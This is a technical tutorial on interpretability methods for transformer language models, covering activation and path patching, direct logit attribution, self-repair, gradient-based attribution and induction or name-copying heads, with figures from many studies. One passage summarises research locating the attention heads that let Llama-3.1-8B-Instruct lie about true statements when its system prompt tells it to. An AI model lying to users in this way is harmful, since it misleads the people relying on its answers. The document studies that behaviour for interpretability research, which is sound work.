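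Wiegreffe and colleagues say attention is useful for referring back to earlier text or copying information between positions because it can read the whole prompt. They offer this as a reason why attention suits the task, but the experiments in that passage don't test it. Patching a head's output doesn't show which token the head read or whether the head raised that token's score. An earlier study of another model, Chinchilla-70B, did examine what that model's "correct letter heads" attend to.

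### Direct logit attribution

The same paper also measured what each sublayer writes straight to the output, a method known as direct logit attribution. The final residual stream is a sum, so if we hold the last normalisation fixed, the logit difference is a sum of contributions too. The contribution of an output c is

direct contribution = (u₁ − u₂) · c / s

where u₁ and u₂ are the unembedding vectors of the two answers and s is the scale by which the last normalisation divides. The formula leaves out that normalisation's learned weights and some constant terms. Nobody has to intervene in the model to calculate it, because all the values come from an ordinary run.

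A patch also measures the effect c has through later layers. Suppose a head in layer 24 writes "second option" in a form that has no direct effect on any letter, and a head in layer 29 turns this into "B". Swapping the layer 24 head's output can change the answer, even though that head's direct contribution is zero in both runs.

In Olmo, patching pointed to the attention output of layer 24, but projection onto the vocabulary showed that the attention outputs that directly separated the right letter from the others were in layers 26, 27 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model may need a few layers to turn the information into higher scores for a letter. They also warn that a negative result from projecting an early layer is uninformative, because the layer may use directions with no simple relation to the vocabulary.

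A component can also make a large direct contribution but have little effect when patched. The MLP in layer 29 raised the scores of all four letters by similar amounts, which made them more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary but barely changed the choice between them. Similarly, if an MLP adds 3 to the same logit difference in both the donor and the recipient run, it may look important in either run, but swapping its output will not change that direct contribution.

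The finding that Olmo's MLPs raise all options alike comes from this projection, which doesn't rule out that an MLP helps a later attention layer pick the right letter. The finding that attention carries most of the effect at layer 24 has stronger support because it comes from patching both sublayers.

### An MLP that dominates the direct contributions

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) reports the opposite balance in a small model that classifies elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is a cubic equation of a certain type. Rank 0 means it has finitely many rational solutions, and rank 1 means it has infinitely many. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. At each prime position, the trace reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime.

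The model is a two-layer encoder with four heads per layer. Every position can attend to every other one, and a special token at the start of the sequence provides the answer. On average over 50 training runs, the model correctly classified 98.7% of the rank 0 curves and 99.5% of the rank 1 curves.

In direct logit attribution, the second layer's MLP had an average absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first MLP and 7.5 times that of a single head. The comparison with one head exaggerates the gap between sublayers because the model has eight heads. If each contributed 1/7.5 as much as the second MLP, their absolute contributions would add up to slightly more than that MLP's. The heads together explained less than 15% of the variance in the logits, which is better evidence that the MLP dominates because it concerns how the output varies between curves.

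Attention is still essential. The special token starts with the same vector for every curve, and an MLP takes input only from its own position, so all information about the curve must reach this token through attention. If a researcher patched both attention outputs there and let the MLPs recompute, the entire stream at that position would take its donor value and recovery would be 1. Patching attention can therefore transfer the whole answer even when the MLP at the same position writes most of the difference in the output.

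The analysis of individual neurons suggests what each sublayer does. A probe could separate the classes well using only 20 of the 512 neurons in the second MLP. The input to each of these neurons was close to a weighted sum of the traces at prime positions. For three of the five neurons that separated rank 0 curves best, the weights closely followed a formula that number theorists already use to estimate the rank. Attention must have brought the information needed for these sums to the special token, and the MLP then applied a threshold.

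Together, the 20 neurons contributed an average of 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank 0 curves and 1.19 on rank 1 curves. The model's prediction of rank 1 depends mostly on the absence of a large contribution towards rank 0. A researcher who looked only at a rank 1 curve would see these neurons contribute little, even though replacing their outputs with those from a rank 0 curve could change the answer.

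Konda ranked all 512 neurons by the size of the output weight connecting each one to the answer, and the top five together separated the classes no better than chance. A large weight lets a neuron change the logits, but the neuron can help separate the classes only if its activation also differs between the inputs.

### The skip connection and the last normalisation

In some tasks, the incoming stream differs between the prompts before attention adds anything. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers to predict tokens in groups of three. Each group contains a cause and two effects in random order, each with a positive or negative value. An effect matches its cause's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols.

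Each model has two layers with a single attention head each, and only 4,051 parameters in all. In the patching experiment, the last groups of the donor and the recipient were identical up to the last token, where they differed. The researchers swapped attention outputs at this token and measured the change in all 19 logits at once:

recovery = (patched − recipient) · (donor − recipient) / |donor − recipient|²

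Each term is now a list of logits. The formula measures how far the change moves the logits along the line from the recipient's to the donor's, as a fraction of the distance between them.

In every model, only one of the two attention layers had much effect, the first in 31 models and the second in 14. Patching that layer did not restore the whole difference, and patching both layers recovered no more. Patching the skip connection alone gave a recovery of 0.469.

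Such a large share for the incoming stream is unsurprising, because the last token differs between the two runs. With the landmark prompts, which both end in "in", the first layer's skip connection would recover exactly 0. The share therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts, and researchers should check whether the two prompts end in the same token before comparing it across studies.

The design also shows that an attention output can differ between prompts without bringing in anything from another position, because a head can attend to its own position as well as earlier ones. The tokens before the last one in the group were the same, and changing the earlier history made no difference, so the attention output must have differed mainly because of the last token. Showing that attention moved information from an earlier position requires prompts that differ at an earlier position.

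Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that attention and the skip connection together account for the entire difference. Replacing both parts replaces the whole vector at that point in the layer, so the combined patch should recover almost all of the difference. But the separate recoveries need not add up to 1, because later steps can combine the parts nonlinearly.

One such step is the last normalisation, which matters a lot in these models. If an effect matches its cause with probability 0.9, one positive effect gives log-odds of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for a positive cause. Two should give 4.4. But attention roughly averages the two tokens, so the part of the stream that favours a positive cause stays about the same.

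Most of the increase comes from the scale s. The stream vector is shorter after two effects than after one, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller s and amplifies everything in the stream. Halving s would double each direct contribution, even though no sublayer had added anything new that favours the answer.

Direct logit attribution can't assign this change to one component, because s depends on the length of the whole sum. A vector neutral between the two answers can still affect the size of the logit difference by making the stream longer or shorter. The four-way patch has the same problem, because replacing one part also changes how much the model scales the other two.

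### Attention and MLPs in tool choice

For a larger model, the balance can depend on how the researcher groups the components. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses between tools, such as a weather service and a translator. The prompt lists the tools, gives a request and starts the answer, so the next token is the start of a tool's name.

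They swapped the output of one head or one MLP at a time between requests for different tools, and measured how each swap changed the original tool's score. The table gives the averages over 10 pairs of tools.

| Effect of patching | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest head | 6.48 | 0.44 |
| Strongest MLP | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| Five strongest heads, added up | 16.1 | 1.45 |
| Five strongest MLPs, added up | 6.8 | 1.49 |
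| All heads, added up | 73.3 | 25.8 |
| All MLPs, added up | 17.8 | 3.4 |

Attention accounts for 80% of the total effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, but heads far outnumber MLPs in both models. Gemma has 272 heads and 34 MLPs, and Qwen has 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs. The average MLP has about twice the effect of the average head in Gemma and about four times the effect in Qwen. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to compare equal numbers of the strongest heads and MLPs. By that measure, heads have the larger effect in Gemma, while heads and MLPs are about equal in Qwen.

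None of these sums measures the effect of patching a complete attention sublayer. Several heads in a layer may supply the same information, so adding their separate effects would count it more than once. Heads may also have an effect only in combination, which patching them separately would miss. A direct comparison requires patching all the heads in a layer together and comparing the effect with that of patching the MLP.

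A further experiment did this with 16 pairs of prompts per model. The prompts in each pair had the same length and differed only in the request. In the middle layers, swapping the attention output at the last token gave a recovery of about 0.4 in both models. In Gemma's first layer, swapping either the attention output or the MLP output at the last token had no effect, but swapping the first MLP's output at the request tokens gave a recovery of 0.34.

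In the first layer of Qwen, swapping either sublayer's output at all the request tokens gave a recovery of 0.99. Wu and colleagues point out that this swap nearly replaces one request with the other, so it provides little evidence about where the model makes its choice. A high recovery for an early sublayer can mean only that the patch has supplied the donor's input to the rest of the model.

A related experiment that swapped the full residual stream at the last token is consistent with the result for the middle layers. Recovery rose from 32% after layer 18 to 76% after layer 20 in Gemma, and from 14% after layer 21 to 69% after layer 23 in Qwen. Much of the information that distinguishes the tools therefore starts to control the answer within a few layers. Part of the increase could also come from MLPs that process information already at the last token.

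Late MLP patches had negative recovery, meaning the donor's MLP output moved the model away from the donor's tool. This can happen if a late MLP lowers the score of whichever answer is ahead. Suppose it lowers the donor's answer by 0.5 relative to the recipient's answer in the donor run, and does the reverse in the recipient run. Copying the donor's output then changes the logit difference by −1. With a gap of 7, recovery is −0.14, and in a linear model the recoveries of the other parts must add up to 1.14.

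A negative value may therefore mean that the MLP moderates a preference that other components have created. It needn't be an error, and it doesn't make the MLP unimportant. A chart that sets negative values to zero, or shows only their size, would hide this moderating effect.

### Effects that extend over several positions

The four-way patch can also miss a sublayer whose output matters at more than one position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a sooner and a later reward. In patching experiments on 71 pairs of prompts, the four sublayers with the largest effects were attention in layer 24, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31, and attention in layer 21.

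The ranking of the MLPs depended on the task. When the model instead had to classify a time horizon as short or long, attention in layer 24 still had the largest effect of any attention sublayer, but the most prominent MLPs were now mainly in layers 8 to 11. An MLP that matters for one question about time therefore may not matter for another.

The chat format places four tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted the residual stream at each one. In layer 31, the vectors for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the first token and formed clearly separate groups by the last. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model processes the preference over several tokens before it starts to reply.

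An invented example shows why this matters for patching. Suppose attention in one layer writes the same signal at all four tokens, and a head in a later layer averages the four copies. The logit difference is −3.5 in the recipient run and +3.5 in the donor run. Swapping the attention output at any one token raises the logit difference by 7/4 = 1.75, to −1.75, so the answer stays the same and the flip rate is 0 at every token. Swapping all four raises the difference to +3.5 and changes the answer every time.

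Recovery is more sensitive here, because it would be 0.25 at each token. But if the later layer responded only when at least three copies had changed, recovery would also be 0 at each token. The sublayer would then appear to have no effect at any position, even though swapping its output at all of them together would transfer the whole answer.

A researcher can test for this by patching one sublayer's output at every position, and then only at the last token. Unlike swapping the full residual stream at every position, this test has no guaranteed result, because the incoming stream and the other sublayer keep their values from the recipient run. If the effect is large across all positions but small at the last token, the next step is to patch groups of neighbouring tokens together.

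## Finding the attention heads responsible

If patching an attention sublayer's output at the prediction position changes the answer, the next step is to find which of its heads caused the change.

1. Patch each head's output at the prediction position on its own and measure recovery.
2. Rank the heads by their average recovery over many pairs of prompts.
3. Patch the highest-ranked heads together, starting with one and adding the next each time, up to some number k.
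4. Repeat step 3 with randomly chosen heads.

Step 3 is necessary because the heads' separate effects don't simply add up. Patching every head in the relevant layers gives the value that patching only the top k should approach.

### Where to patch a head

A head computes a weighted sum of the value vectors from the positions it attends to. Call this sum z. The model joins the z vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. This gives the same result as multiplying each z by its own block of the matrix and adding the products:

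attention output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_HW_H

Replacing one z with its donor value therefore changes only one term. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) patches heads at this point in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer has 28 heads, and each head supplies 128 of the 3,584 numbers that enter the output matrix.

Where to patch matters more in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. Replacing a shared value vector would change all four heads. Each head still has its own z vector, because it has its own query and therefore its own attention weights, so the input to the output matrix is still the right place to patch a single head. To test the keys or values, a researcher can patch them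 for the whole group or give one head a modified copy.

### Patching the top heads together

Yang, Chan and colleagues used this procedure in *Representations in Motion* (2026) to study lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model judge whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true, and instructed it in the system prompt either to be helpful or to lie. The direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones was similar in both conditions in earlier layers. In later layers, the direction in the lying condition rotated until it was nearly the opposite of the honest one.

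To find the heads involved, Yang and colleagues ran the honest prompt and replaced each head's activation with its average from the lying runs. They used 20 prompts that told the model to lie, with up to 100 statements each. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, and the few with a large effect were mainly in layers 13 to 15.

Yang and colleagues then patched the top heads together, increasing the number from one to 30. A few heads recovered most of the effect on the answer, and the rotation increased as the effect did. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the rotation. They don't conclude that the rotation causes the lie, since the heads could produce both.

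A random control is a weak test if its heads are drawn from the whole model. Layers 13 to 15 contain fewer than one in ten of Llama's heads, so a random set of five will often include none from those layers. Such a set could fail simply because its heads are in the wrong layers.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a stricter control. They gave GPT-2 Medium prompts that list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. When they blocked the attention of a few middle-layer heads from the last token to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

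Ranking heads by their separate effects can also put duplicates at the top. If the two best heads carry the same signal, patching the second as well may add little, while a lower-ranked head would have added something new. A researcher can avoid this by patching the best head, measuring the others again with that patch in place, and repeating. Choosing five of Llama's 1,024 heads this way takes 5,110 runs per pair of prompts.

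### Restoring the context of a head

A head that matters in normal runs may have almost no effect when a researcher patches it alone. Hindupur and colleagues ran into this problem in a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct names the larger of two numbers. Suppose the donor prompt contains 99 and 61, so its answer is the first number, and the recipient prompt contains 12 and 61, so its answer is the second. A successful patch makes the model answer 12, because it transfers the position of the larger number and not its value. The researchers therefore compared the scores of 12 and 61 and did not count 99 as a success.

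The comparison starts at the last token of the second number, before the prediction position. A head in layer 14 attends from there to the first number and brings information about it. Hindupur and colleagues found that a single head written into a corrupted residual stream has almost no effect. When they searched layer 14, they therefore restored the stream from layer 13 at the same position as well, and used that restoration alone as the baseline:

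added effect of the head = recovery (stream and head) − recovery (stream alone)

With three numbers they restored the whole stream. With two, they restored only its component along the direction that represents the second number.

Another of their experiments shows how much the context can add. They changed the first number, patched single directions in the activations, and counted how often the model's answer switched to the smaller number.

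| Patch at the second number | Answers that moved |
|---|---|
| Direction for the second number, in the layer 13 stream | 0% |
| Direction for the first number, in the head's output | 46% |
| Both | 67.5% |
| Whole stream after layer 14 | 82.5% |

The layer 13 patch has no effect by itself, but it makes the head's patch much more effective. The second number is the same in both prompts, but its vector may already reflect the first number, which earlier layers could attend to. If the recipient's vector stays in place, it may counteract the head's patch.

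A success rate of 46% is also much more than "almost no effect". The difference may come from how the heads were patched, because Hindupur and colleagues trained the head's direction to change the answer, whereas the search replaced each head's ordinary output. Researchers should therefore run the search both with and without the restored context, as they did for two numbers.

Hindupur and colleagues patched heads at the prediction position without restoring anything else. In the three-number task, recovery from patching the whole residual stream at the last token rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20. They patched each head in that layer separately and compared the results with patching the whole attention sublayer. Head 27 attends from the last token to whichever number is largest.

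### Path patching

Patching a head measures its total effect, including the changes it causes in later layers. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes through the network. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study connections between heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes.

Their simplest example has an early component f₀ and a later component f₁:

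output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The term f₀(x) appears twice, once inside f₁ and once outside it. Path patching treats these as separate copies, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with an input of 1 in the recipient and 2 in the donor.

| Where f₀ takes its donor value | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3² + 2 + 1 = 12 | 0 |
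| Outside f₁ only (direct path) | 3² + 4 + 1 = 14 | 2 |
| Inside f₁ only (indirect path) | 5² + 2 + 1 = 28 | 16 |
| In both places | 5² + 4 + 1 = 30 | 18 |

The total effect of f₀ is 18, but only 2 of this reaches the output directly. An attention head whose output determines where a later head attends can likewise have a large total effect on the logits but little direct effect.

In a transformer, measuring a head's direct effect on the logits takes three runs.

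1. Run the donor prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the recipient prompt and save the outputs of all the heads and MLPs.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the donor's output in the chosen head, and overwrite every later head and MLP output with its saved recipient value.

The change can then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the last normalisation. To measure the head's effect on a later head's query instead, the researcher records the later head's query in a run like the third one. The researcher then runs the model on the recipient prompt once more, inserting only this query and recomputing everything after it.

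Merullo and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 Medium in this way, using 1,000 prompts about coloured objects and a variant of each that asks about a different object. They first found heads that directly affect the logits, such as head 14 in layer 15. These heads attend from the last token to the colour words. By patching into their queries, the researchers found three main heads in layers 11 and 12, which attend to the question. They then patched into the values of those three heads, at the repeated name of the object, and found heads in layers 6 and 9 that respond to the repetition. A search for direct effects alone could have missed all but the first group.

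Studies differ in what they count as a direct effect. Merullo and colleagues patched only the paths between heads and let the MLPs recompute, so their direct effects include whatever the MLPs add. Variengien and Winsor counted only the route through the residual connections, with no other component in between. A head that acts mainly through an MLP could therefore rank high by the first measure and low by the second.

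As *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, path patching on its own identifies important heads but not what they do.

Path patching can also test a complete explanation. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, gives them the original input, gives all other paths a different input, and measures how far the output moves:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the listed paths intact) / (average change with no path under study intact)

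Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head attends to "athan" and raises its score as the next token. In the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer marks "athan" as the token that follows "N", and the induction head uses that mark to find it.

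They tested this on 100,000 text samples in a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. The simplest account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding paths through first-layer heads, mainly where those heads attend from a token to itself, raised this to 48.6%. Much of the heads' behaviour can remain unexplained even after the right heads are identified.

### Self-repair

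Removing a head often changes the logits less than the head's direct contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an early example.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair at the level of whole layers in a language model recalling facts. They removed an attention layer and measured how each layer's effect on the most likely token changed. Another attention layer compensated, while the effects of most later layers changed little. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for why backups develop.

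In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair to the last normalisation, the MLPs and other attention heads. The compensation for a removed head was imperfect and noisy, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

To detect self-repair, a researcher compares the direct contribution that disappears with the fall in the logit difference:

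compensation = lost direct contribution − fall in logit difference

In an invented example, a head directly contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.6. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.4, or 70% of the head's contribution. Comparing the direct contributions of the other components with and without the head shows which ones compensated.

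| Component | Intact run | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Late MLPs | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 2.7 | +0.1 |
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

The later head behaves like a backup. The MLPs may only be lowering the leading answer by less because its lead is now smaller, the effect McGrath and colleagues described. The small rise in everything else could come from the final normalisation, which amplifies the remaining terms if removing the head shortens the vector.

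The total score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the researcher should also remove the head and its suspected backup together. If removing the head alone lowers the logit difference by 0.6 and removing the backup alone lowers it by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, each head probably compensates for the loss of the other. The researcher can also remove only the first head and freeze all later components. The logit difference should then fall by the head's full direct contribution of 2.0, apart from the effect of the last normalisation.

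Later components can respond to a patch as well as to a removal. When Variengien and Winsor made Pythia-2.8b's heads attend to a character's name while the prompt still asked for the season, late MLPs contributed 26% less than usual. They suggest that the MLPs could still access the original question and may have counteracted an answer that didn't fit it, but they didn't test this.

Recent work still takes self-repair into account. The preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which cites both earlier studies, makes a general claim of self-repair in its title. Hindupur and colleagues say that their patches show which components are sufficient to change Qwen's answer, but not which are necessary, because the model might solve the task in another way if those components were missing. The amount of compensation may differ between models, so researchers should measure it in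 the model they are studying.

### Heads that retrieve only one city

The ranking in step 2 averages over prompts, which assumes that the same heads are responsible for the answer on most of them. This assumption fails in Pythia-2.8b for questions about short stories. For each prompt, Variengien and Winsor listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total direct effect on the answer. On average, the lists for two prompts shared only 18% of their components.

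Some of this variation could come from the measurement, since the result of path patching depends on the choice of a second prompt. The researchers checked this by repeating the measurement on the same prompt with different second prompts. When they averaged each measurement over 20 second prompts, the overlap was 83%, so most of the variation came from the prompts under study.

Grouping the prompts by question explained only part of it.

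| Question | Overlap between prompts |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 56% |
| Season | 43% |
| Character's name | 33% |
| Character's occupation | 28% |
| City | 23% |

For the city question, Variengien and Winsor found heads whose contribution depends on which city is named. Head 9 in layer 22 attends to the city and contributes directly to the answer when the city is Cusco, but contributes little for other cities. Head 3 in layer 20 does the same for Valencia. Late MLPs made the largest direct contributions on the task as a whole. Variengien and Winsor describe this part of their study as preliminary.

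Ranking heads by their average contribution can miss a head that matters for only a few inputs. Suppose a dataset contains 20 cities in equal numbers, and one head contributes 3.0 for Cusco and nothing for the others. Its average is 0.15, so it ranks below a head that contributes 0.2 every time. If each city has its own head, a top-k list based on averages may contain none of them, and patching the listed heads will recover less than patching the whole attention sublayer.

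In a swap between two cities, with Cusco as the donor's answer and Valencia as the recipient's, patching the Cusco head should increase support for Cusco, and patching the Valencia head should remove that head's support for Valencia. Patching either head alone transfers only part of the difference, and both may be irrelevant for another pair of cities.

Researchers can check whether the responsible heads vary between answers by ranking heads separately for each answer and reporting how often each head exceeds a threshold. They should also test the top k heads on answers that they didn't use for the ranking. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a hypothesis with a small average error can still fail badly on some inputs, where a distinct mechanism may be at work. They take the absolute value of each error before averaging so that positive and negative errors don't cancel.

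Merullo and colleagues reported much more overlap in GPT-2 Medium, where 25 of the 32 most important heads for coloured objects were also among the top heads for completing sentences with the right name. This is compatible with the result for Pythia because Merullo and colleagues compared two lists of heads, each based on a whole dataset, whereas Variengien and Winsor compared individual prompts. Two tasks can share most of their top heads on average even if the heads involved vary from prompt to prompt.

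### Estimating the effects with gradients

Patching every head of Llama 3.1 8B at one position takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts. For 20 positions and 100 pairs, the total is about 2 million. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation:

estimated effect = (donor activation − recipient activation) · gradient in the recipient run

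The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and does one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. This is enough to estimate, for every head and neuron at once, how much swapping its activation between the prompts would change the logit difference. The estimate would be exact if the logit difference were a linear function of the activation. In a real model, it is most reliable for small changes, and swapping between two prompts can change the activation a lot.

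Hindupur and colleagues used a version of this method to search 37,888 MLP neurons in two layers of Qwen. They applied a patch that changed the larger number's position and estimated how much freezing each neuron would weaken the patch's effect. They ranked the neurons on 128 examples, then froze the top ones on 400 others and compared the result with freezing random neurons. Twelve neurons ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. Freezing these 12 significantly reduced the patch's success.

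Attribution patching can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their attention scores. In the recipient run s is 8, which gives a weight of 0.9997, and in the donor run it is −8, which gives 0.0003. Swapping in the donor's query therefore moves nearly all the attention to the other token. But the curve is almost flat at s = 8, with a slope of 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the change is only 0.0003 × 16, or about 0.005, and attribution patching would rate the query as unimportant.

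Cancellation can also hide a component. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.2 through a later MLP, for a total effect of 0.8. If the gradient gives the correct value for the direct path but −2.0 for the indirect one, the estimated total effect is zero.

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, modifies attribution patching to deal with both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights after the swap instead of relying on their gradient. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, so that a path through that layer can't offset the others.

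These methods are best for drawing up a shortlist of components, which the researcher then patches exactly. Exact patching shows which shortlisted components had overestimated effects, but not which important components were left off the list. To check for those, the researcher should also patch a random sample of low-ranked heads, preferably including some from the layers where patching the whole attention sublayer had a large effect.

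## How an attention head copies a token, and how to test that it does

The usual explanation for a head that changes the answer is that it copies the answer from earlier in the prompt. To copy a token, the head has to attend to it from the prediction position and write a vector at that position that raises the token's logit. Different weights control these two steps, so a researcher can test them separately.

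### The QK and OV halves of a head

Let xᵢ be the normalised residual stream at position i. A head's output there follows from three formulas, where j stands for any position up to and including i:

score(i, j) = xᵢ · W_QK xⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = softmax of the scores over all j

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV xⱼ

Here d is the width of the head. W_QK combines the query matrix, which acts on xᵢ, with the key matrix, which acts on xⱼ. W_OV combines the value and output matrices. A change in the query at the last token can therefore change where the head attends without changing what each source position would contribute if attended to.

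In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has a width of 64, so W_OV can pass on at most 64 independent directions. A copying head therefore can't reproduce the whole source vector, but it only has to keep enough of it to single out one token from the vocabulary.

The simplest path through a head runs straight from a token's embedding to the logits. If e(t) is the embedding of source token t and u(v) is the unembedding vector of a candidate answer v, full attention to t adds this amount to the logit of v, apart from the effects of normalisation:

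contribution of t to v = u(v) · W_OV e(t)

To copy a token t, a head must add more to t's logit than to the logits of other tokens. Adding 4 to every logit, for example, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

### A copying score

When a late head attends to a token, the vector at that position usually contains much more than the token's embedding. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore measured copying in GPT-2 small using the residual stream after the first MLP. They multiplied the vector at each name by a head's W_OV, as if the head had put all its attention there, and converted the result to logits. The copying score is the share of cases in which that name has one of the five highest logits.

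In 1,000 samples, all three name mover heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The name mover heads' weights would therefore copy names in general, including names that are not the answer.

The copying score doesn't measure the size of the effect. Dividing W_OV by 100 would not change the order of the logits, so the score would stay the same, but the head would contribute almost nothing in an actual run. The score also doesn't measure where the head attends.

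### A worked case with three names

Suppose that a head attends from the prediction position to three names, and that full attention to one name adds 4 to that name's logit and nothing to the other two.

| Name | Attention weight | Added to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| John | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Tom | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The head raises Mary's logit by 3.4 relative to John's, which multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to John's by about 30. If the three names started with equal logits and were the only candidates, Mary's probability would rise from 33% to 94%.

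If the head attended equally to all three names, it would raise each name's logit by 1.33 and favour none of them, even with the same OV weights. If full attention to a name instead lowered its logit by 4, attention of 0.9 to Mary would lower Mary's logit by 3.6. Copying requires both selective attention and OV weights that favour the attended token.

### Induction heads

The classic example of copying is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains "Ada Voss" and later "Ada" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Voss" next. Assuming each word is one token, this takes four steps.

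1. In an earlier layer, a previous token head at "Voss" attends one position back and adds information about "Ada" to the stream at "Voss".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head forms a query from the current token.
3. The query matches the key at "Voss", because that key now includes the information that "Ada" came before. The head attends to "Voss".
4. The OV weights copy "Voss" to the current position and raise its logit.

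The mechanism needs two layers because the key in step 3 depends on what another head wrote in step 1. Researchers call this key composition. Without step 1, a head at the second "Ada" could attend to the first "Ada" by matching identical tokens, but it would have no direct way to attend to the word that followed.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues turned the description into a behavioural test using a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that ordinary associations between words cannot predict what comes next. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

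Wang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, using sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6 showed both behaviours. One head in layer 2 and one in layer 4 attended most consistently to the previous token.

The simplest form of this account did not explain most of the induction heads' effect in the two-layer model discussed earlier, and later work has broadened it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the same kind of circuit can also use partial matches. The paper studies synthetic sequences in which each token depends on the previous k tokens.

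In their construction, k heads in the first layer each fetch the token at a different distance, so every position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. A head in the second layer compares the k most recent tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. If each match adds β to the attention score, the weight on a position is proportional to

e^(β × number of matching tokens)

Suppose k is 2 and three earlier positions hold the tokens X, Y and Z. Both preceding tokens match at X's position, one matches at Y's, and neither matches at Z's. With β = 2, the circuit predicts X with a probability of about 87%, Y with about 12% and Z with about 2%. With β = 5, X gets over 99%, and the circuit behaves like the classic induction head. The lower β is useful when exact matches are rare, because shorter matches still provide some evidence. According to the paper, trained transformers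 learn the predicted attention patterns.

The choice of source need not depend on the tokens before it. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on sequences where each token depends on one token a fixed number of steps back, such as one, two or three. This distance, or lag, differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it.

The paper constructs a circuit with three attention layers. The first layer calculates how likely each token is under each possible lag, the second averages these values over the sequence, and the third attends to the token at the lag that fits best. In the paper's experiments, attention-only models with two layers could not solve the task.

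The third layer copies the selected token into the residual stream, but the model predicts a distribution over the tokens that can follow it. If B usually follows A, the model can copy A and predict B. "Copying" has a looser meaning here than in the copying score, which measures the direct increase in the same token's logit.

### The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit for copying a name completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

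Copying alone can't solve the task, because a head that copied every name would support John as well as Mary. The model also has to identify John as the repeated name and reduce the copying heads' attention to it. Wang and colleagues attributed the model's performance on the task to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Act at | Mainly attend to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Mark the token with the name before it |
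| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition and its location |
| Induction | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Provide a similar signal by another route |
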